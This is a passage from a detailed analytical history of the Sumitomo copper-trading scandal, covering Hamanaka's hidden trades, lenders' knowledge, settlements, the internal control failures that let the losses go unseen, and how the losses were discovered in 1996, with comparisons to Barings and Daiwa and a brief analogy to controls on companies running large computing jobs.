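4. The "B" account paid US$0.70 a tonne for the day's finance.

This was a one-day loan secured by copper, though on paper it was a purchase and a sale. The charge works out at about 9 per cent a year on copper at US$2,800 a tonne. For all 8,098 warrants, it would have been about US$142,000 a day. At that rate, keeping a tonne off the market for a month cost US$21, while the backwardation rose to more than US$300 a tonne.

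The CFTC put the total financing at more than half a billion dollars, which fits the value of the warrants. The partners could therefore own nearly all the copper in LME warehouses without putting up the purchase price themselves. Merrill Lynch owned the warrants from about half past twelve until trading began the next day, and it also profited by lending some of them out on its own account at the inflated rates.

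### What the corner achieved

Copper prices rose by more than 50 per cent over two years, according to Wood. The CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Sections 6(c) and 6(d)*, its 1998 settlement with Sumitomo, found that prices reached about US$2,800 a tonne before Hamanaka's reassignment in May 1996 and fell below US$2,000 after the company announced his dismissal. Hamanaka did not cause all of the rise. Spink noted that a strike at Codelco, Chile's state mining company, could explain the high price in May 1996. But production was otherwise strong that year, so the strike could not explain a backwardation that had come and gone since November.

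A corner also tends to become harder to sustain, because high prices attract more copper, which the holder must also buy to keep control. The CFTC found that metal moved from Comex warehouses in Arizona to the LME's warehouse in California, where it fetched more. Slate pointed out in July 1996 that anyone who corners a market must eventually sell the withheld stock, often at a loss. It thought Hamanaka could have left the market with modest losses and large gains, but he kept trying to push the price higher.

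The CFTC's figures suggest that the gains from the manipulation were much too small to cover his losses. The CFTC imposed a penalty of US$125 million on Sumitomo and wrote that this was approximately what the company had gained. That is less than 5 per cent of the US$2.6 billion that Sumitomo eventually lost. The estimate may not include profits from earlier years, since the CFTC believed the manipulation had gone on for much longer than the period it examined.

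Slate also argued that Hamanaka was carrying out a company strategy. His later conviction for forging his superiors' signatures makes this harder to believe, because an employee following orders should have been able to get real signatures. But brokers could plausibly have believed it, because a corner that raised the value of Sumitomo's copper looked like something the company might want.

### What the lenders knew

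The 1999 order contains the most detailed findings about any lender. According to the CFTC, responsible staff at Merrill Lynch correctly concluded that the partners had no genuine commercial need for the copper. They knew that the partners owned most of the warrants and were withholding them, and that this had raised the price. One of the partners' representatives had discussed the withholding strategy with them.

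Merrill Lynch could also compare the partners' story about sifting warrants with what they did. It had approved a separate US$100 million credit line to finance the copper they said they would select, but they never used it. Merrill Lynch saw no sifting and no deliveries to customers that would have supported the story. Its staff could tell this from the firm's own records, without access to Sumitomo's books.

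These findings concern the purpose of the trades. They do not establish whether Merrill Lynch knew that Sumitomo's management had not approved the trades, because a broker could have recognised a corner and still believed that management had ordered it. The two companies settled, so no court tested the findings.

J.P. Morgan maintained that it had seen nothing suspicious. John Fullerton, who ran its commodities business, told bank examiners in 1996 that Sumitomo was a reliable counterparty and a global player in base metals. He added that J.P. Morgan had never worried that a March 1996 trade was unauthorised.

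A lender mainly wants to know whether the borrower will repay, and Sumitomo could. In *Implications of trading losses by Sumitomo Corporation*, Phillips (1996), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress that the company was meeting all its obligations to American banks even after it announced the losses. A lender's credit check therefore offered Sumitomo little protection, because the stronger the company's finances were, the less a bank had to fear from lending to its trader, whatever he did with the money.

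In December 1996 J.P. Morgan signed a confidential agreement with bank regulators to improve its internal controls in several businesses, including copper trading. CNNfn reported that it was the only American bank the regulators reprimanded over Sumitomo, and that outsiders did not know exactly what it had done wrong.

### Fines and settlements

Merrill Lynch paid the CFTC a US$15 million fine in 1999. Sumitomo paid US$150 million in 1998, of which US$125 million was a penalty and US$25 million was for restitution. The Los Angeles Times' *Merrill Agrees to Settle 2 Copper Cases* called Sumitomo's penalty the CFTC's largest ever. In August 1998, Sumitomo also agreed to pay US$99 million to American traders in copper futures and options (Los Angeles Times, 1998). Wood later put Sumitomo's settlement with futures traders at about US$134 million.

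Sumitomo then pursued its lenders. American Banker's *Merrill to Pay Sumitomo $275 Million for Loss* reported that Merrill Lynch would also pay an undisclosed sum in legal fees. According to Fraud Intelligence's *Costly copper*, Merrill Lynch insisted it was not admitting that it should have known the trades were unauthorised.

Sumitomo sued J.P. Morgan and Chase, alleging that the banks had helped Hamanaka disguise loans. A federal judge refused to dismiss the suits in October 2000, according to American Banker's *High Stakes*, which noted that Sumitomo might recover three times its losses under American racketeering law. J.P. Morgan called the suit baseless and accused Sumitomo of shifting the blame for misconduct that Sumitomo's managers said they had not detected. The two banks merged soon afterwards.

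Sumitomo's dispute with the broker Credit Lyonnais Rouse ended in 2004. Business Recorder (2004) reported that Sumitomo withdrew all its allegations of dishonesty against the broker. UBS, the successor to Union Bank of Switzerland, settled with Sumitomo in 2006 for ¥10 billion, or US$86 million according to *UBS settles copper dispute with Sumomito*.

| Firm | Amount Sumitomo claimed | Settlement |
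|---|---|---|
| Merrill Lynch | not reported | US$275 million plus legal fees |
| J.P. Morgan | US$735 million | US$125 million |
| Credit Lyonnais Rouse | not reported | a contribution to legal costs |
| UBS | ¥27.9 billion | ¥10 billion |

The three known settlement amounts add up to about US$486 million, just under a fifth of Sumitomo's losses. J.P. Morgan paid 17 per cent of the claim against it and UBS 36 per cent. The payments are weak evidence of what each lender knew, because none of the four admitted wrongdoing and companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial.

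### Records outside Sumitomo

Each of these arrangements left records at another firm. Brokers had statements of open contracts and credit lines, the banks had signed swap agreements, and Merrill Lynch had records of a purchase and a sale for each night of financing. Hamanaka had no way to remove such papers from a bank's files in New York, even if he kept them from his colleagues in Tokyo.

Phillips told Congress that, shortly after Sumitomo announced its losses, the banks contacted the company to review and confirm all outstanding copper transactions. Sumitomo's accountants could have started the same check in any earlier year by writing to every bank and broker that dealt with the copper team. An AI developer that rents chips can similarly ask its suppliers for their own records of what it used.

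If the accountants had asked J.P. Morgan only for a list of copper trades, the bank could have listed the swap as one, and it might have matched Hamanaka's entry. They also needed to ask what the bank had paid Sumitomo at the start of each contract, what Sumitomo still owed, and who had signed. A copper trade that began with a US$400 million payment to Sumitomo would have been hard to mistake for a hedge.

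Accountants could still have missed a lender whose name they did not know. Bank statements would have helped, because even a disguised loan has to arrive in some account, as the US$205 million did in Hong Kong.

Outsiders found it harder to see the whole position. When the LME investigated in 1996, a J.P. Morgan company refused to give it more than minimal information about a customer's account. Gilbert concluded that exchanges should require reports of clients' positions, which would have let the LME add up what each broker saw separately. Sumitomo could already have done this, because the accounts were in its own name.

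## Why Sumitomo's internal controls did not catch the trades

Hamanaka kept his losses secret for about ten years while working at Sumitomo's head office, although the company could have asked its brokers and banks for their records at any time.

### What the court and the regulator found

When the Tokyo District Court sentenced Hamanaka in March 1998, Judge Yoshifumi Asayama said that Sumitomo's "overemphasis on profit-making" and its personnel policy had made the crimes more serious, according to The Japan Times. He added that an internal investigation in the early 1990s had exposed a lack of proper control over the copper team, but that Sumitomo had not taken effective measures to correct it.

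In its order later that year, the CFTC quoted more of the judgment, which found that Sumitomo "developed no effective system for controlling the action of the dealing team". The court also found that the company had looked only at the profit Hamanaka showed, trusted him too much and left him in his position for a long time. The CFTC agreed that the monitoring was inadequate and found that company officials had overlooked signs of misconduct, including some of Hamanaka's actions that they knew about.

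Neither criticism came out of a contested hearing, because Sumitomo was not on trial in 1998 and settled with the CFTC without admitting or denying the findings. Both criticisms are also quite general.

More specific claims appear in the Courts of Japan judgment of 2004, in Sumitomo's suit against the bank that had lent to Hamanaka. The bank listed failures in Sumitomo's controls to show that the company was partly to blame for its own loss. The bank had an obvious interest in arguing this, and the court decided the case on other grounds. But according to the judges' summary, Sumitomo replied only that the quality of its controls was irrelevant to the claim, and did not dispute the bank's facts.

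Five ordinary checks could have exposed the scheme, and each has a counterpart in a company that runs large computing jobs.

### Check 1: segregation of duties

Segregation of duties is the rule that whoever makes a transaction does not also approve, record or settle it. In a trading firm, the traders are the front office, and the staff who record and settle the trades are the back office.

Suppose Hamanaka buys 400 contracts by telephone and records them only in his notebook. The broker sends a confirmation to the back office, where a clerk looks for the trade in the ledger, cannot find it and asks the copper team. The clerk can do this without suspecting anyone or understanding copper. Hamanaka must then enter the trade, invent an explanation or get the broker to send its paperwork elsewhere.

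The bank said that Sumitomo, unlike other trading houses, had no such division, and that Hamanaka managed his own positions and checked them with outside firms himself. In February 1994, Sumitomo notified LME members that Hamanaka would confirm his own orders and arrange payment himself. This supports the bank's account, because a company with a working back office would have had little reason to send such a notice.

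Hamanaka's promotions removed another safeguard. The CFTC found that the head of the Non-Ferrous Metals Department had overall supervision of his trading in the 1970s. According to the civil court, Hamanaka became deputy head of that department in December 1993 and its head in January 1995, while still leading the dealing team. He therefore held the post responsible for supervising his own trading in the year he cornered the copper market. The next person above him was a director responsible for the whole metals division.

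Barings, a British bank that collapsed in February 1995, had the same weakness. Nick Leeson ran both trading and settlement at its futures office in Singapore. He put losing trades into error account 88888, which the bank had set up for minor mistakes, and sent London false reports of his profits. The account had lost S$2.2 billion, or about US$1.5 billion, by the time the bank failed.

Staff who work separately from a trader are a limited check on him if he is their only source of information. Employees of Sumitomo's Hong Kong subsidiary worked for a different company in a different country, but they still paid for non-existent warrants on Hamanaka's word.

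### Check 2: reconciliation with brokers and banks

Reconciliation means comparing two independently kept records of the same activity and explaining every difference. This example uses invented numbers of contracts:

| Broker | Sumitomo's ledger | Broker's statement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| B | 1,500 | 6,500 | 5,000 |
| C | no account | 3,000 | 3,000 |

An accountant who writes to every broker in the ledger will find a problem at one of those brokers but will miss an account at a broker the ledger omits. It is safer to start with a list of all the firms that might hold an account. Sumitomo had something close to such a list, since it had sent notices of Hamanaka's authority to LME members in 1994 and again in September 1995.

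The bank alleged that Sumitomo's internal auditors had repeatedly recommended regular checks of balances with LME dealers, and that the company made no concrete improvement. If so, its own staff had identified the check that would have exposed the notebook trades. The allegation fits Judge Asayama's finding about the investigation in the early 1990s, and that finding is better evidence because the judge had no stake. In April 1996, Sumitomo's finance staff compared a single bank statement with the company's records and found entries that did not match, which showed how effective such a check could be.

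The outside record has to reach the checker directly. Toshihide Iguchi, a bond trader at the New York branch of the Japanese bank Daiwa, covered up US$1.1 billion of losses by secretly selling securities that belonged to the bank and its customers. Bankers Trust held these securities and sent Daiwa monthly statements. Usborne (1995) reported in *Dark secret of Mr 52* that the statements went first to Iguchi, who disposed of them and forged replacements on Bankers Trust's stationery.

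Daiwa learned of the losses in July 1995, when Iguchi confessed in a letter after hiding them for 11 years. One of his forged statements showed US$4.6 billion of securities. Daiwa then asked Bankers Trust directly and learned that the real figure was US$3.5 billion. An employee who had checked the books against the forged statements each month would have found nothing wrong.

### Check 3: tracing cash and credit to recorded trades

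In this check, an accountant matches each payment or loan to a trade in the books, then asks for proof that the trade was real. Because every warrant is for a specific lot of copper, an accountant in Hong Kong could have asked which lots the subsidiary had bought with its money, and nobody could have answered.

The Courts of Japan judgment concluded that Sumitomo's business departments could not raise money from banks without the finance department's consent. Sumitomo said the rule was partly meant to stop a department from acting on its own. But departments did not generally need the finance department's approval to choose a bank for a commercial transaction, and Hamanaka's loans looked like commercial transactions. In May 1995 he told the bank that he did not have to consult the finance department if he raised money through copper trades.

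The US$205 million that the bank sent to Hong Kong that July came under a pair of swaps, each on about 249,354 tonnes of copper. The final payments depended on the copper price in November:

- Under one swap, the bank paid Sumitomo the amount by which the price was above US$3,220 a tonne or below US$2,380.
- Under the other, Sumitomo paid the bank the amount by which the price was above US$2,380, plus the amount by which it was below US$3,220.

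If copper was at US$2,800, Sumitomo paid US$420 twice, or US$840 a tonne, and received nothing. If copper was at US$3,500, it paid US$1,120 and received US$280, a net payment of US$840. Sumitomo would owe US$840 a tonne at any price, or about US$209.5 million in total. It had therefore borrowed US$205 million for four months at a little over 6 per cent a year.

The court called the arrangement extremely unnatural because the parties could have signed a loan agreement instead. A finance officer who read both contracts together could have discovered the loan with simple arithmetic.

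The bank also said that Hamanaka asked for a different type of contract in February 1996 because an unduly large tonnage might attract the finance department's attention. The previous contracts had covered about 287,000 tonnes, while the new one covered 100,000 for a loan of almost exactly the same size. If the bank was telling the truth, Hamanaka believed the finance department watched the tonnage of copper trades, and he knew how to reduce it without borrowing less.

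At Barings, the head office itself sent cash from London to Singapore whenever Leeson's office asked for it, although head office staff could not match the requests for US dollars to any trading records. In December 1994 a settlements clerk wrote to a colleague that one set of Leeson's figures might be "plain rubbish". The payments continued, and about S$1 billion went to Singapore in the three weeks before the collapse.

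### Check 4: limits on total size and a test of business purpose

A limit caps the number of contracts a team may hold. A test of business purpose checks which purchases or sales of metal those contracts hedge.

Sumitomo told the civil court that it had limits on copper trading, and that its president approved them every year. But a limit works only if someone counts all the trades. If the limit is 8,000 contracts and the ledger shows 5,000, the report to the president will show the team within its limit, even if another 60,000 contracts are recorded only in a notebook or held in accounts that an outside merchant trades.

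The test of purpose would have been harder to pass. If the bank's figure for the copper team's physical business was right, the forward contracts that Sumitomo and its partners held in September 1995 would have hedged about four years of sales. Some of those contracts had other explanations, but managers who knew the total would have had good reason to ask for those explanations.

Sumitomo could also have questioned Hamanaka's reported profits. A merchant that hedges properly earns only the difference between its buying and selling prices. Suppose a team reports a profit of US$50 million on 500,000 tonnes, but its sales contracts show an average margin of US$30 a tonne. The team earned only US$15 million from trading metal, so the other US$35 million must have come from bets or false entries. According to the court, Sumitomo took Hamanaka's profits as a reason to trust him, when unusually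 high profits from a hedged business should have made it less trusting.

Sumitomo may not have wanted to question Hamanaka's trades. The Japan Times reported the judge's finding that the company had effectively condoned his speculation, although it officially did not speculate in commodities. A manager who already tolerates some speculation is less likely to be alarmed by contracts that do not match the physical copper business.

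### Check 5: rotation, compulsory leave and follow-up of warnings

Rotation and compulsory leave put another person at the trader's desk. A hidden position needs constant attention, because brokers telephone about contracts falling due and lenders want repayment. The loan the civil court examined fell due in November 1995 and again in February, April and May 1996. A successor who took over any time after the loan began would have heard from the lending bank within about four months.

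Trading houses usually rotated their staff after two or three years. If Sumitomo had moved Hamanaka out of copper, his successor would have needed years to learn the market as well as he knew it. Compulsory leave is much less disruptive. Usborne wrote that the US Federal Reserve's guidelines called for every employee of a securities firm to take two consecutive weeks off each year. At Daiwa, Iguchi almost never took more than two or three days off, and the bank regarded this as a healthy sign.

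A trader's absence can expose hidden losses, as it did at Barings. Leeson fled Singapore on 23 February 1995. Colleagues who went to his office that night traced the losses to account 88888 within about 90 minutes, though they may have been so quick because some of them already knew of the account.

Removing a trader from his post does not stop him from making deals if outside firms go on dealing with him. Sumitomo removed Hamanaka as head of the department in May 1996, but nearly three weeks later he renewed the bank's loan by oral agreement. The bank maintained that it had received no formal notice of his removal.

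Someone who does not depend on the trader also needs to follow up warnings. Barings sent internal auditors to Singapore in the summer of 1994. They recommended that Leeson stop running settlement, that an independent officer monitor his risks and that London review how much money his office needed. Barings followed up none of these recommendations. The auditors had also drafted a recommendation to reconcile the exchange's demands for margin with the money coming from London, but they dropped it after Leeson objected and a senior manager backed him.

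A firm's written assurance that it has fixed the problem is not enough either. In 1993 Daiwa told American bank examiners that it had separated Iguchi's trading and settlement duties, but it had not. At Sumitomo, the investigation in the early 1990s found the weakness, but the hidden trading continued for years afterwards.

### Distance and nationality

Leeson and Iguchi both worked far from their head offices. The South China Morning Post's *Regulators fail allotted task* pointed out that Hamanaka worked at headquarters in Tokyo, where internal and external checks should have covered him fully. Distance from head office therefore cannot explain why Sumitomo's controls missed his trades.

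The three men also controlled the information their employers received. London relied on figures from Leeson's office, and Daiwa relied on statements that Iguchi had handled. Hamanaka had the authority to confirm trades with brokers himself. Sumitomo's accountants worked nearby, but that made little difference if the brokers' paperwork went to him.

Some commentators blamed Japanese business culture. The Yomiuri Shimbun, Japan's largest newspaper, complained of the "lax risk management of Japanese companies" (quoted in the Spokesman-Review's *Unauthorized trades produce huge loss*). A consultant in New York told Usborne that the Japanese still trusted individuals without asking questions. But managers at Barings, a British bank, trusted Leeson in much the same way. *A Analysis of Corporate Governance Issues for Large Japanese Multinationals* (Weston, 2005) compared Sumitomo, Daiwa and the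 carmaker Mitsubishi Motors, and concluded that all three had ignored clear signs of trouble but that only the Mitsubishi case was peculiarly Japanese.

### What Hamanaka's superiors knew

Many people doubted Sumitomo's claim that Hamanaka's superiors did not know about the trades, and the CFTC made no finding on it. In October 1996 the management consultant James Abegglen told Dorman that it seemed "quite odd" that such large-scale trading had gone unnoticed for so long. The Japan Times' *Sumitomo settles copper trading suit* (2001) still described the deals as "what the company said were unauthorized".

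Investigators questioned whether one man could have sustained the cover-up, although Hamanaka said he had acted alone (Time, 2012). His claim is weak evidence, because the criminal court thought he was withholding part of the truth and he had begun the hidden trading with Shimizu, his boss at the time. The main dispute is about the managers above the copper team after Shimizu left in 1987.

The forged signatures support Sumitomo's account. Prosecutors also investigated whether management was involved, and no executive was ever held criminally responsible. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because a manager can know a lot about a scheme without leaving enough proof for a criminal case.

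On 20 February 1996 the head of the bank's Tokyo branch visited the director in charge of Sumitomo's metals division, with Hamanaka present. In the civil case, the bank said the director had confirmed at this meeting that he knew about the loans and accepted them. Sumitomo said the visit was a courtesy call of 20 or 30 minutes. The Courts of Japan judgment rejected the bank's version because the branch head admitted that he had not studied the contracts beforehand and had brought no papers about them to the meeting. The court also found that Hamanaka had never reported the loans to the company.

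That ruling covers the loans from one bank, not what managers knew about the trading. Judge Asayama's finding that Sumitomo condoned speculation suggests they knew something. The most likely explanation is that some managers realised Hamanaka was betting on copper and were content with the profits he reported, but did not know he was losing enormous sums.

Even if the metals director had known everything, the scheme would not have been authorised. The loans would still have needed the finance department's consent, which he could not give, and by Sumitomo's account the limits on copper trading needed the president's approval. If he had kept quiet about either, he would only have been helping to break the company's rules.

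### How controls can make a scheme look approved

Some of Sumitomo's real procedures made Hamanaka more convincing. In early November 1995 a credit officer at the bank asked what authority Hamanaka had to take the loan, and why the bank had not obtained the approval of Sumitomo's board. A colleague cited a notice of authority in the metals director's name. He added that if the bank insisted on board approval, Sumitomo would probably repay the loan rather than renew it, and that the loan was very profitable for the bank.

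Around 29 November the bank also received a certificate in the name of Sumitomo's president. It allowed the director and Hamanaka each to sign for Sumitomo in metal exchange trades and related transactions. Two days later both men signed a master agreement, which sets standard terms for all later trades between two firms. There was no mention of a US$250 million loan in either the certificate or the agreement.

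According to the Courts of Japan judgment, the documents were not enough because they confirmed that Hamanaka could trade copper, but the bank needed to know whether he could use copper trades to borrow money. The bank's employee could easily have asked Hamanaka's superiors or the finance department, and the court held that the employee was grossly negligent for not doing so.

A company's president approves a trading limit, the auditors see that the recorded trades are within it, and the managers see a profit. Each can reasonably but mistakenly assume that the others have looked more closely. The trader can then point to the president's approval and a clean audit, although none of these people has seen the hidden trades. A genuine signature on a broadly worded document may help him more than a forged one, because the person who signed it will confirm that it is real.

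To avoid this, the person checking has to ask someone other than the trader about the specific transaction. The director would have said yes if the bank had asked him whether Hamanaka was authorised to trade copper. The bank should have asked the finance department whether it had approved a loan of US$205 million to be paid into an account in Hong Kong.

### Consequences and reforms at Sumitomo

Tomiichi Akiyama, who had moved from president to chairman, resigned in February 1997 to take responsibility for the losses. According to SourceWatch's *Tomiichi Akiyama*, he addressed his resignation letter to Martin London, the American lawyer leading the company's internal investigation. The CFTC's 1998 order named London as Sumitomo's counsel, so the investigation was not independent of the company.

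A shareholder also sued over the losses. The Japan Times' *Sumitomo execs to pay redress for losses* (2001) reported that Akiyama and four other former executives agreed to pay the company ¥430 million in a settlement that an Osaka District Court judge mediated. It was the largest sum a company had received from a shareholder's suit of this kind, but only about 0.15 per cent of the ¥285 billion loss. Because the parties settled, the court did not rule on whether the executives had failed in their duty to supervise Hamanaka.

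There is little public evidence about how Sumitomo changed its controls. The Shashi's *The rogue copper trades (the Hamanaka affair)*, part of a website on the history of Japanese companies, credits Sumitomo with disclosing the loss and cooperating with the American and British authorities. It describes the reforms in general terms, as new systems and a culture in which its leaders keep talking about ethics. The CFTC also praised Sumitomo's cooperation. Its order required the company to pay, obey the law, assist with further inquiries and not dispute the findings in public. It did not require Sumitomo to set up a separate back office or confirm its open contracts directly with brokers.

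## Outside warnings and the discovery in 1996

People outside Sumitomo had been complaining about Hamanaka for nearly five years before the company removed him. Most complaints were about the copper price, but an early one was about false paperwork, which Sumitomo could have checked against its own accounts.

### Threlkeld's complaint, 1991

David Threlkeld was chairman of DLT, a metal trading firm. He first learned of problems with certain trades from memos by an employee, Paul Scully, according to The Independent's *US reopens copper trader death inquiry*. Scully died in a house fire shortly after raising his concerns. Police did not establish the fire's exact cause at the time, and reopened the case after the scandal broke.

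In 1991 Threlkeld sent the LME's chief executive, David King, documents showing that Hamanaka had asked for confirmation of several large copper trades that had never taken place. Rodgers (1996) reported in *SIB carpeted trader five years ago* that King told the LME's members about the documents and informed the Securities and Investments Board (SIB), then Britain's main financial regulator. Hamanaka and another Sumitomo representative came to the SIB to explain, at a meeting King also attended.

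King would not repeat their explanation in public. Rodgers understood them to have said that Sumitomo needed the documents for the Japanese tax authorities, and a Sumitomo director told the press that those authorities were satisfied. If that was their explanation, it was a poor one, because they were more or less conceding that the trades did not exist.

Sumitomo could have settled the matter by checking its ledger for the trades. If they were recorded, the accounts contained false entries, and if not, someone needed to find out why the head copper trader wanted paperwork for them. Instead, the trader went to London to explain the documents himself, even though he was the one under suspicion.

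According to The Northern Miner's *Collapse of copper price wreaks havoc on LME*, after the LME approached Sumitomo, the company investigated and found nothing. But if this was the internal investigation that Judge Asayama later criticised, Sumitomo did find something and failed to act on it.

About a year after Threlkeld's letter, another trader gave a similar account to the Securities and Futures Authority, which supervised LME brokers, but Hamanaka kept his job.

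### Action against the price and a broker, 1991 to 1993

In December 1991 the LME limited the premium that traders could charge for copper with the nearest delivery date. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin cited a New York Times report that some traders suspected an attempt to squeeze supply. Sumitomo denied hoarding copper.

Such a limit protects a seller who cannot find metal in time by capping what the owner of the metal can charge. But it works the same way whoever caused the shortage, so the LME could impose it without finding out what Sumitomo was doing.

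Copper became scarce again in 1993. Many brokers concluded that Hamanaka was cornering the market, and some reportedly complained to the LME, according to The Independent's *Hamanaka cornered by betting against the market*. He denied rigging prices and argued that demand for copper would outstrip supply for years.

Copper buyers who later sued Sumitomo alleged that it had acquired options to buy 1,005,000 tonnes, about a tenth of world production, and that the LME's intervention on 8 September that year prevented a second phase of the deal. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin summarised these allegations when deciding whether the suit could proceed, but did not rule on whether they were true.

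In October 1993 the broker Credit Lyonnais Rouse apologised to the LME for its part in the squeeze and paid £100,000. Spink called the payment a fine, while the press report cited by the court described it as a contribution to the exchange's costs. Some traders blamed Sumitomo, one of the broker's clients, but the LME had no power to discipline a client.

King said that the LME had told Sumitomo in 1991 and 1993 that it was concerned about the size of the company's trading, and that it had introduced reports of large positions. According to the Canadian Encyclopedia, the LME examined Hamanaka's trading again in 1993 and took no action. Both accounts can be true, since the exchange restricted prices and penalised a broker but did not act against Hamanaka.

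### Full warehouses and high prices, 1995

During the corner, traders noticed that LME warehouses still held a lot of copper even though buyers were paying a steep premium for immediate delivery (backwardation). This is unusual, because such a premium normally gives owners a strong reason to sell or lend their metal. One obvious explanation is that somebody is holding it back.

The Northern Miner reported that Hamanaka said Sumitomo needed the copper in case its supplies were interrupted. But when the company had to explain its stock in Long Beach, California, it said the metal was for immediate orders, according to Spink. Metal for immediate orders should leave the warehouse within weeks, while an emergency reserve should stay there. Long Beach's delivery records would have been a simple way to test Sumitomo's answer.

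In May 1995 Mary Schapiro, who chaired the CFTC, publicly questioned the LME's ability to police itself. That November, at the height of the corner, the LME opened an investigation into the backwardation. King announced the following May that the prices for immediate and three-month delivery should stay within 1 per cent of each other. By then they were about US$300 apart, or roughly 11 per cent.

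### Why the exchange and regulators were slow

Sumitomo was not a member of the LME, so the exchange could not inspect its accounts or punish its staff. King said in June 1996 that the fault lay with the management of a corporation "which is not in our jurisdiction". Phillips told Congress that no banking supervisor in any country regulated Sumitomo either.

This is only a partial excuse. British regulators had questioned Hamanaka in person in 1991, and the SIB had legal powers, which it used in the later inquiry, to take evidence from brokers' clients. The regulators could also have asked Sumitomo to send someone from outside the copper team to answer Threlkeld's complaint.

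Because Hamanaka traded through many brokers and intermediaries, the LME also could not see his whole position. The intermediaries, known as introducing brokers, were not LME members. The copper buyers' lawsuit alleged that one British firm, Winchester, had let its clients trade anonymously.

Some of the trading took place in private deals outside the exchange. The head of one LME broker told Spink that such deals made up at least a third of the firm's business. Business Standard's *Rogue Copper Trader Sentenced To 8 Years In Prison* (1998) reported that the LME still maintained that Hamanaka had operated beyond its reach and that it had privately alerted Sumitomo. But the 1995 corner depended on LME forward contracts and on copper in LME warehouses.

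The LME also had commercial reasons to act cautiously. Comex limited the size of a client's position, and Sumitomo's American subsidiary stopped trading there in 1993. The LME had no such limits, and King thought Comex had been less successful because of them. On 13 June 1996, a few hours before Sumitomo announced its losses, he said the LME did not believe anyone was manipulating the market.

### Gilbert's case for reporting client positions

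Gilbert dated the manipulation to 1991 or earlier and argued that it was not illegal under British financial services regulation. He thought deterrence was better than prosecution even if it had been illegal. A prosecutor can act only after prices have been distorted, and must then prove what the trader intended.

Gilbert therefore proposed that exchanges require clients' positions to be reported, and that they publish combined totals. These would show other traders how concentrated the market was without revealing individual positions.

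He found no evidence that the LME had done too little. His case for stricter rules rested on an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. A cable maker that has never traded on the LME still pays the LME price for its copper. When that price is false, the exchange and its members don't bear the cable maker's costs, so they have too little reason to prevent false prices, and a regulator can justifiably demand more of them.

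Sir Andrew Large, the SIB's chairman, raised the main practical objection when he asked whether stricter rules on exchanges would lead people to find other ways to trade. But a corner like Hamanaka's needed the copper in LME warehouses, so a manipulator could not have moved everything off the exchange.

Reporting positions would not have shown that Hamanaka's trades were unauthorised. The LME already knew that Sumitomo's trading was unusually large and had told the company so. Even if the exchange had known the exact tonnage, Hamanaka could still have said that the contracts were Sumitomo's policy. Only Sumitomo's management could confirm or deny that, so the totals had to reach someone outside the copper team.

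Some of the reforms followed Gilbert's approach. After a £750,000 review that the LME paid for, the SIB recommended that the exchange publish better information about trades between its members, according to *SIB Releases Report Into LME In Wake Of Sumitomo Scandal*. *Fixing the world's metals warehousing* (Thomas, Brown and Mason, 2013) reported that a 1997 inquiry by Alan Whiting, a former Treasury official, led to an overhaul of the LME's rules and limits on traders' positions.

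### From the inquiries to the announcement

American and British regulators began looking at the copper market together in 1995. On 14 June 1996 the CFTC (1996) said it had been investigating the market and Sumitomo's trading for more than seven months, so the investigation began by mid-November 1995. Jeremy Orme, who led the SIB's team, concentrated on the causes of the backwardation. Lloyd Parry and Cope (1996) reported in *How a UK inspector halted the progress of the maverick trader* that this inquiry led to Hamanaka.

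Two sources at the CFTC told the Associated Press that the agency had interviewed Hamanaka in April 1996. That month, Sumitomo's finance staff found a bank statement that did not match the company's books. Sumitomo reassigned Hamanaka on 8 May, and he confessed on 5 June.

Copper prices fell sharply between his removal and the announcement. Most of the dates and prices below come from Spink and from The Northern Miner's *Copper markets still shaky following Sumitomo debacle*.

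| Date in 1996 | Event | Copper price per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 May | Sumitomo reassigns Hamanaka | US$2,715.50, the year's high |
| 17–20 May | Herbert Black, a Canadian scrap dealer, sells 50,000 tonnes, and Hamanaka does not respond | down 12 per cent |
| 5–6 June | Hamanaka confesses | sharp fall on 6 June |
| 11 June | Rumours of his dismissal spread | another sharp fall |
| 13 June | Sumitomo announces a loss of US$1.8 billion | US$2,145 before the news |
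| 14 June | Markets react | as low as US$1,860 |
| 25 June | Traders fear that Sumitomo will sell its copper | US$1,745 for immediate delivery |

Copper reached its high for the year the day after Hamanaka lost his post, so most traders had evidently not yet heard. Sumitomo had usually met heavy selling with heavy buying, so its failure to respond to Black strongly suggested that something had changed. The three-month price had fallen 21 per cent from its peak before the company said anything about losses.

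Japanese newspapers suggested that Sumitomo could have announced the losses sooner. Its executives rejected this and said they had cooperated fully with the authorities. The eight-day delay after the confession gave the company time to start counting the losses, but it also gave an advantage to anyone who had heard the rumours.

### The decisive clue

Accounts differ on what gave Hamanaka away:

- **An outsider's use of an account.** Lloyd Parry and Cope reported that Sumitomo demoted him because it suspected he had let someone outside the company trade copper in its name.
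- **An unknown bank account.** They added that further investigation uncovered an account in Sumitomo's name, which had apparently funded the secret trades. Hamanaka confessed when he realised that the company was about to expose him.
- **Misdirected bank papers.** Sumitomo's president, Akiyama, said that bank documents normally went straight to Hamanaka. The company became fully aware of the scheme when some went to the finance department by mistake, the Los Angeles Times reported.
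- **A trade in the accounts.** Unnamed officials told The Spokesman-Review that Hamanaka slipped in early May by registering a secret deal through the normal accounting channels.
- **A bank's warning.** The Northern Miner reported that an offshore bank had alerted Sumitomo to trading vouchers that did not agree with its books.

The evidence is strongest for the outsider's account and the bank papers. The CFTC later confirmed the outsider's account in its findings on the "B" accounts. Those findings explain why Sumitomo might have removed Hamanaka before it knew about the losses. Akiyama's direct testimony supports the bank papers, which also fit the mismatch that the finance staff found in April.

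The unknown bank account could be part of the same discovery, since Sumitomo might have learned of it from a statement sent to the wrong department. The offshore bank's warning could be another version of the same event. The story that Hamanaka registered a secret trade himself has the weakest support, because it comes only from unnamed officials. A reporter or official may have mistaken a bank document that reached the accounts department for a trade that Hamanaka had entered there.

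Most likely, the regulators' questions and the April mismatch made Sumitomo suspicious, the company removed Hamanaka over the outsider's account, and a search of bank records then led him to confess. The exact order of events in April and May is uncertain. Akiyama may also have preferred a story about misdirected post, which made the concealment sound skilful and the discovery accidental.

Tull (1996), in *Remarks of John E. Tull, Jr., Acting Chairman*, said he was proud of the part the regulators' joint investigation played in uncovering the losses. But the CFTC's own statement ten days earlier had said that Sumitomo discovered the losses and informed the agency on 13 June. The regulators were investigating prices, and their inquiry put pressure on Sumitomo to examine its trader. They do not seem to have known about the hidden losses before the company told them.

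### How US$1.8 billion became US$2.6 billion

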